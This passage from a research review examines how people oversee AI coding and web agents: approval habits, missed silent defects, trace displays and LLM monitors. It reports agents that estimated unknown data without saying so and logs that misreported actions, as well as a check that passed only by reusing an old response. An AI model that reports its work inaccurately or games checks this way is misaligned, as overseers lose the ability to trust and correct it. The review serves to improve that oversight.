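Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is reasonable, because a developer who checked everything would lose much of the time the agent saved. But the rules are risky because plans, passing tests and tidy code can look the same whether or not the work contains a silent defect.

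### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had completed 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

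Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. But some people may have interrupted without following the work closely. In 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without reading its reasoning. In another 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. The data don't show how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

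A developer can also be more careful with one kind of check than another. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

To measure how well people catch dangerous requests, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

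This correct rejection rate is very low, given that the errors were visible on the screen. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a working developer. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check. But the decline within sessions fits the interviewees' habit of saving their attention for plans and finished code.

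*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found a similar gap. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Such a developer could read every line of the double-charge fix and still miss that the agent had deleted payment records while testing it, because the deletion would not appear in the diff.

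Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents approved agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did. This may be because people who use agents heavily hear about more incidents and also have more requests to approve.

Experts also give an agent more to do at a time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to rate how much users seemed to know about their task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An expert's prompt led to an average of 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Across all sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but about 20% of those about how to do it.

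Sessions rated intermediate or higher ended in verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novice sessions. This isn't good evidence that experts catch more errors, because the model's rating of expertise depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent. People who caught mistakes were therefore more likely to count as experts. Passing tests could also count as verification, so a session could end in "verified success" with an undetected defect in the code.

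### A right answer from a wrong method

Developers who look only at results can miss errors in how an agent reached them. Passi and Singh describe such a case in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. Scientists in a computational biology laboratory were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks.

One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed and then averages those values across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked.

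In another task, an agent had to label the moments when a walking fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher first checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. This check takes seconds and exposes a badly wrong analysis, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it.

Even this check can miss an error. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The legs still alternate on the plot, and the program runs without an error message.

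The first case is a good argument for letting experts see how an agent worked, since the answer alone gave no sign of trouble. But the complete record can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about 29 minutes to read. Passi and Singh recommend choosing what to show people based on the task and their expertise.

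These cases show how errors escape notice, not how often. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works are not fully independent.

### Six tasks with planted defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch an agent's errors. The 36 participants were 25 years old on average. Six rated themselves beginners in Python, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions for tasks such as billing members and recording attendance.

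The agent's code was correct on two tasks and had a silent defect on two others. On the remaining two, the code failed the required checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants saw how their solutions had done after the first three tasks, then completed the other three.

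All participants used the same interface, and the researchers did not vary whether it showed the agent's reasoning. The experiment can therefore show where oversight is difficult, but not whether displaying the reasoning, or any other remedy, would make it easier.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Their success varied greatly with the defect.

| Task | What the faulty code did | Defects resolved |
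|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged classes when one began exactly as another ended | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first status reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Waiting list | Kept the request listed first, not the one made first | 5 of 11 |
| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

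The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The refund defect was probably easiest to find because the task included refunds, which gave participants a reason to test one. To find the defect in the class times, they had to think of the case where one class ends exactly when the next begins.

### Where oversight broke down

In the billing task, the agent wrote a function to calculate how much each member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The function should have subtracted refunds, but it ignored them as if they were cancelled charges. If a member paid $40 and later received a $40 refund, the function would return $40 instead of zero.

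The required checks would not reveal the mistake, and rerunning the example in the instructions might not either. Testing a cancelled charge is a more thoughtful check, but it would also miss the mistake because the code handled cancelled charges correctly. To find and fix it by testing, a participant had to test a charge with a matching refund, recognise that the result was wrong, correct the code and test it again. A participant could also find the mistake by reading the code carefully.

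Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got through these steps in all 71 tasks with silent defects.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
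| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Participants usually found it hardest to decide what to test. They did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of the misses came from people who made no effort. In 29 of the 43 misses, they never checked anything specific to the task. In only nine did they have evidence of the defect and then misread it or fail to fix it.

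Some participants left that decision to the agent. One copied the instructions into a message and asked the agent to handle unusual cases. This can work, but an agent that has misunderstood refunds may repeat the mistake in its tests. By contrast, another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't mix capital and lower-case letters, tested input that did, and found the defect in the tags.

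Displayed reasoning might have helped at this point, but only if it had mentioned that the code treated refunds and cancellations alike.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants usually didn't realize when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they resolved one. Developers' confidence would therefore be a poor way to decide which changes need a second review.

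Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. But people used the scale differently, so the researchers could learn little from a rating without comparing it with the same person's other ratings.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more. Participants spent longer on the class times than on billing, yet only one of the 12 found the defect in the class times.

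They also spent a larger share of their time without typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they did not (43%). They may have been reading or thinking, which a company would miss if it measured oversight by counting developers' messages and test runs.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The last figure is imprecise because the seven advanced programmers had only 14 such tasks between them, of which they failed to resolve about six. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found no such benefit from experience when programmers judged assertions, but most of their participants were professionals, while this study included beginners.

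Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, perhaps because people often don't find out about the defects they miss. Participants in this experiment learned about theirs halfway through, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They made extra checks about as often as before but chose them better and were more likely to recognise a defect. Practice may have contributed to the improvement, and one participant said that learning of a failure had made him suspect a trap.

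A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people. Fading attention alone would not explain such a low figure, since it should have returned the rate to about the 39% resolved by participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure. The low figure may be partly chance, or correct code may have reassured people who had just seen the agent fail. Such reassurance would be a serious problem for developers whose agents are usually right, because most of their reviews follow a change that worked.

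## Which ways of presenting an agent's work help people find its mistakes?

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most people who missed silent defects had never tested anything specific to the task. A better display might have pointed them to a test that would reveal the defect, such as a charge with a matching refund. Several research groups have built displays meant to make an agent's work easier to check, and a few have measured how well people do with them.

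The studies' results seem to conflict. In two studies, people who saw a structured account of an agent's run were much faster and more accurate than people who read the raw log. In another, a carefully designed display did not help people catch more wrong answers, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they missed. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks the researchers gave people.

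### Three jobs for a display

A developer might use a display to judge a finished result, to interrupt a run, or to diagnose a failure they already know about.

| Job | Question in the double-charge case | What the developer knows at the start | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a finished result | Is this fix right? | The result, which may be sound or faulty | Accepting sound work and rejecting faulty work |
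| Interrupting a run | Should I stop the agent before it deletes these payments? | Only what the agent has done so far | Stopping harmful actions in time and leaving the rest alone |
| Diagnosing a known failure | Why did the payment tests fail? | That something went wrong | Finding the cause and a fix that works |

People diagnosing a failure already know that something is wrong, so they have a reason to look. In the inequality for when a check is worth making, p, the chance that something is wrong, is 1. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they didn't go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". So even if a display explains failures well, people may not open it when the agent's code contains a silent defect.

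Interrupting a run is harder than diagnosing it afterwards because nobody knows yet how it will end. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for AI supervisors, tests the two separately. Before each action that can't be undone, the supervisor must decide whether to step in, which it can do only once per run. It loses credit if it lets a mistake through or spoils a run that would have succeeded.

The errors a person can catch also depend on when they review the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command.

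### The step-by-step trace

Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* on Magentic-UI, a program whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's existing display. It listed the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions and the final answer, next to a live browser view and a series of screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan or take over the browser, so they had to interrupt runs as well as judge results.

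Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. Ten of those were on one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to an online order, although the cart contained only two.

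Participants found the text long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. The study didn't compare the trace with another display, so it can't show that the trace caused these mistakes. But small errors got through even though people could inspect every step.

### A flowchart, citations and a list of requirements

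The researchers then designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation display gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. Below that, it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would not bring guests.

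This study tested people only on judging finished results. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, each judged three results with each display, two wrong and one right. They could always open the full trace as well. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong results judged correctly (of 23) | Right results judged correctly (of 12) | Average time |
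|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 (39%) | 11 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 (52%) | 10 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 (65%) | 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the list of requirements and assumptions and worst with the flowchart. But the difference was only six judgements of wrong results, and each display came with its own set of tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may have been harder to find.

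The specification also took the longest. Some participants couldn't tell how its items fitted into what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays. But they liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant valued the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, and said the other displays suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any".

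Participants' preferences were a poor guide to usefulness. They liked the full trace least on average, but ranked it first when asked which display would best help them check an answer.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said it was because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another was reassured because the agent had gone to the right website and opened the staff directory.

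These agents often made mistakes within a step, so the sequence of steps still looked sensible. For example, to calculate the saving from an annual aquarium pass, an agent should open the aquarium's website, look up the prices and do the arithmetic. A flowchart of those steps looks much the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up.

A short calculation shows how little such a process reveals. Suppose three in four of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then changes the odds that the answer is right from 3 to 1 to

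3 × 0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 3.35 to 1

The chance that the answer is right rises only from 75% to 77%. Someone who feels much more confident after reading the process has overestimated its value as evidence.

Seeing the agent's process can still help people notice a missing step. One participant rejected a wrong result because the agent, asked to find a review by a parent, had never checked whether the reviewer had a child. For the double-charge fix, a flowchart might show that the agent skipped the payment tests. It would be less likely to show that order numbers repeat, because "add a check for repeated order numbers" looks like a sensible step. A specification could list "order numbers never repeat" as an assumption, which the developer could then check.

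### Linking requirements to evidence

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most promising features in one interface. It kept the full trace and added a list of assumptions and a list of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking an item took the user to highlighted text and screenshots that supported it.

Twelve new participants judged four finished results with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per result and could search the web freely. The table gives the published averages and counts calculated from them.

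| Measure | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Right results accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong results rejected (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when rejecting a wrong result | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

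Accuracy differed by two judgements out of 48, both about correct results. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface. The vehicle experiments had a similar outcome.

The accuracy gain was a Hedges' g of 0.18, which is a difference in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. People rejected wrong results about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but the interval for that difference also includes zero.

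The clearest change was in people's confidence when they accepted a wrong result, which averaged 3.64 with the original trace and 4.82 with the new interface (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the original trace, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong results they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. A company using the original trace could therefore have used people's doubts to help decide which answers to check again.

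The check marks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface also showed it as met. The charts in the vehicle task repeated the system's mistakes in the same way. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

### What studies of 12 people can support

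Twenty-four wrong results per interface are too few to rule out a useful improvement or a harmful decline. If each judgement were independent, the true difference in the correct rejection rate could be anywhere from about 28 percentage points worse to 28 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%, researchers would need about 375 wrong results per interface. With two per person, that means nearly 190 participants.

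The confidence result also rests on only 11 wrongly accepted answers per interface, too few to reliably estimate how much confidence a checklist adds. It is still a good reason to measure confidence in a larger study.

Small studies can't establish that a specification is better than a flowchart. They are more useful for learning why people make mistakes. Several participants independently said that a reasonable process had convinced them, and designers can act on that without knowing how common it is. The studies are also good evidence that the new interface didn't make errors obvious, since people still accepted almost half of the wrong results.

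Participants could also repeat the agent's task themselves, and many did. The researchers think this may have reduced the differences between the interfaces. In everyday use, people would probably check less, so the display could matter more.

### Showing only the pages that matter

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) further reduced what people have to read. They examined 96 recorded web tasks and marked the steps a person would need to see to check the agent's answer. On average, an agent took about 12 steps, and only three were needed for checking. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches and ordinary navigation.

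Their tool picks out the web pages the agent relied on and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. If an agent looked for the cheapest apartment in the wrong city, the user can see the wrong location in the search box and correct it there. In a test where 14 people also judged finished results, the tool reduced the time and effort spent on tasks they completed correctly. This comparison leaves out the tasks people got wrong, so it doesn't show whether they missed fewer errors.

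A shorter display can also leave out the evidence that matters. The tool found 86% of the relevant pages, so it missed about one in seven. Someone who looks only at the selected pages cannot easily tell what is missing.

The same idea could work for code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claim about an outcome in an agent's report to the action that verified it. An interface could then mark any claim without such an action. If an agent reported that all tests passed but had never run them, the developer would see this without reading the trace. The interface would not mark the claim when there is a silent defect, because in that case the agent did run the tests and they passed.

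### Diagnosing failures in coding agents

Displays for coding agents have produced much larger improvements, though in tests of diagnosis. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a diagram. Each action is a symbol linked to the ones before and after it. Actions that took longer have larger symbols, and failed actions are red. Users can click a symbol to see the original record.

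The researchers tested the diagram with 20 people who had used coding agents. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions. Some questions were about what the agent had done, and others were about where an error had occurred or what had caused it. Participants saw the VibeTrace diagram for half of the questions. For the rest, they saw the ordinary log from OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace is built on.

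| Measure | Ordinary log | VibeTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 seconds | 44.0 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant, which is good evidence that a structured record helps people understand a run when they have a specific question about it. But the researchers wrote the questions, and participants could tell from each one what to look for. A developer reviewing a change that appears to work has to think of the question without that help.

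VibeTrace's diagram resembles the flowchart that did worst in the Magentic-UI comparison. The two results are compatible, because a diagram can show where a command failed without showing whether a finished answer is right. If an agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds, none of its actions would have failed, so the diagram would show none of them in red.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) also tested how well people diagnose an agent's failures, using those of a GPT-4 agent that tried to solve short Python problems. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each studied three failures, one in each of three formats: the raw trace, the raw trace with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and a structured report. The report contained a diagram of the run, a written explanation of the cause and recommended fixes.

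| Measure | Raw trace | With general explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: correct cause | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: time to understand | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Developers: quality of proposed fix (1 to 5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Developers: confidence (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Others: correct cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: time to understand | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

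Non-technical people with the structured report identified the cause more often than developers with the raw trace. Confidence rose along with accuracy, unlike in the last Magentic-UI study.

The size of these gains is doubtful. Each figure comes from ten people who each looked at one failure. The report also gave participants a cause and a fix, so a high score may partly show that they could repeat what they had read. More than half of the failures Joshi collected happened because the agent reached its limit on attempts, which Joshi sometimes set as low as one or two. Such failures are probably easier to explain than a misunderstanding about how a shop numbers its orders.

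The reports could also be wrong. Joshi's system put about four in five failures in the right category, and the published averages do not separate out the failures it miscategorized. For those, a clear diagram and a confident explanation of the wrong cause could be worse than a confusing log.

### Interrupting a run

People who supervise an agent while it works need to notice when to step in. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. They compared four strategies, which differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user was involved.

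The strategy affected how often users faced a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one. Agents took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but users' ability to stop such actions once they were visible did not improve as much.

In the double-charge case, a developer who reviews the plan might add a rule that the agent must never delete payment records. The rule makes a harmful deletion less likely, but it doesn't help the developer notice one the agent attempts anyway. People can miss even an action they were asked to approve, as most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study did.

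Chen and colleagues also found that having a stop button was not enough, because whether users stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. Participants did not rate any one strategy best on every measure.

Written reasoning can make such moments harder to catch. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, using a screen that showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. These are self-reports, and the study had no comparison display, but they fit the earlier result from nuclear control rooms, where crews with extra screens about an automated agent noticed fewer problems in the plant.

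Even a developer who notices a problem may hesitate to interrupt if it means losing good work. VibeTrace lets users go back to an earlier action, give the agent new instructions and continue from there. In a trial with eight experienced users, one found that the agent had built a web application in the wrong visual style. He returned to the point just before development began, which preserved the earlier discussion of features. The correction took less work as a result, but he had noticed the problem in the finished application. Yan and colleagues did not test whether VibeTrace helps people interrupt sooner.

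### Pointing out decisions that need confirmation

Most of these displays leave people to decide which parts of the agent's work to question. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model acting as a monitor could make that choice. The model picks out decisions that the user should confirm and links each one to evidence in the code or the action trace.

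The researchers built three sets of 100 test cases. For the first, they removed requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitor had to find choices in the code that the instructions no longer covered. For the second, they changed the code so that it broke the written requirements but still passed its existing tests. For the third, they cut off real coding sessions just before the user objected to something, and the monitor had to identify the decision behind the objection.

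The researchers compared giving the monitor the original material with giving it an organised version. To organise it, a program grouped the session record into activities without using a language model. Each activity linked a request to the agent's actions and response, and every item included a reference to its source. The monitor then decided which choices mattered.

The organised record usually helped, though a few models did slightly worse with it on some measures. In the real sessions, the eight models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases with the original record and in 37% to 61% with the organised one. Long sessions were harder. In the longest third, three of the models averaged 42% with the original record and 53% with the organised one. Finding the right evidence did not guarantee that a model understood the decision.

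Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks with known problems. In one, a check of an online service had passed only because the program reused an old response. In another, an apparent improvement came from training a model on data reserved for testing it. Codex told the user about the problem in all five cases with the method and in none without it. Five selected cases can show that the method sometimes works, but not how often it would or how many needless questions it would raise.

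This approach could support both judging and interrupting, because the monitor can review a plan, a change of approach or a finished result. For the double-charge fix, it might prompt the developer to confirm that order numbers never repeat, and link to the function that creates them. A developer who knows that the numbers restart every January could answer at once without reading the agent's reasoning.

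A monitor could make oversight worse if developers treat anything it doesn't flag as safe. In the experiment with silent defects, people without a monitor resolved 39% of the defects. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of such defects and developers resolve 80% of those it flags. They would resolve 48% of all the defects, even if they stopped looking for others. But if the monitor flagged only 40%, they would resolve 32%, which is worse than having no monitor. Which case is more realistic depends on how developers respond to the flags, but Sun and colleagues' benchmark tests only the models that produce them.
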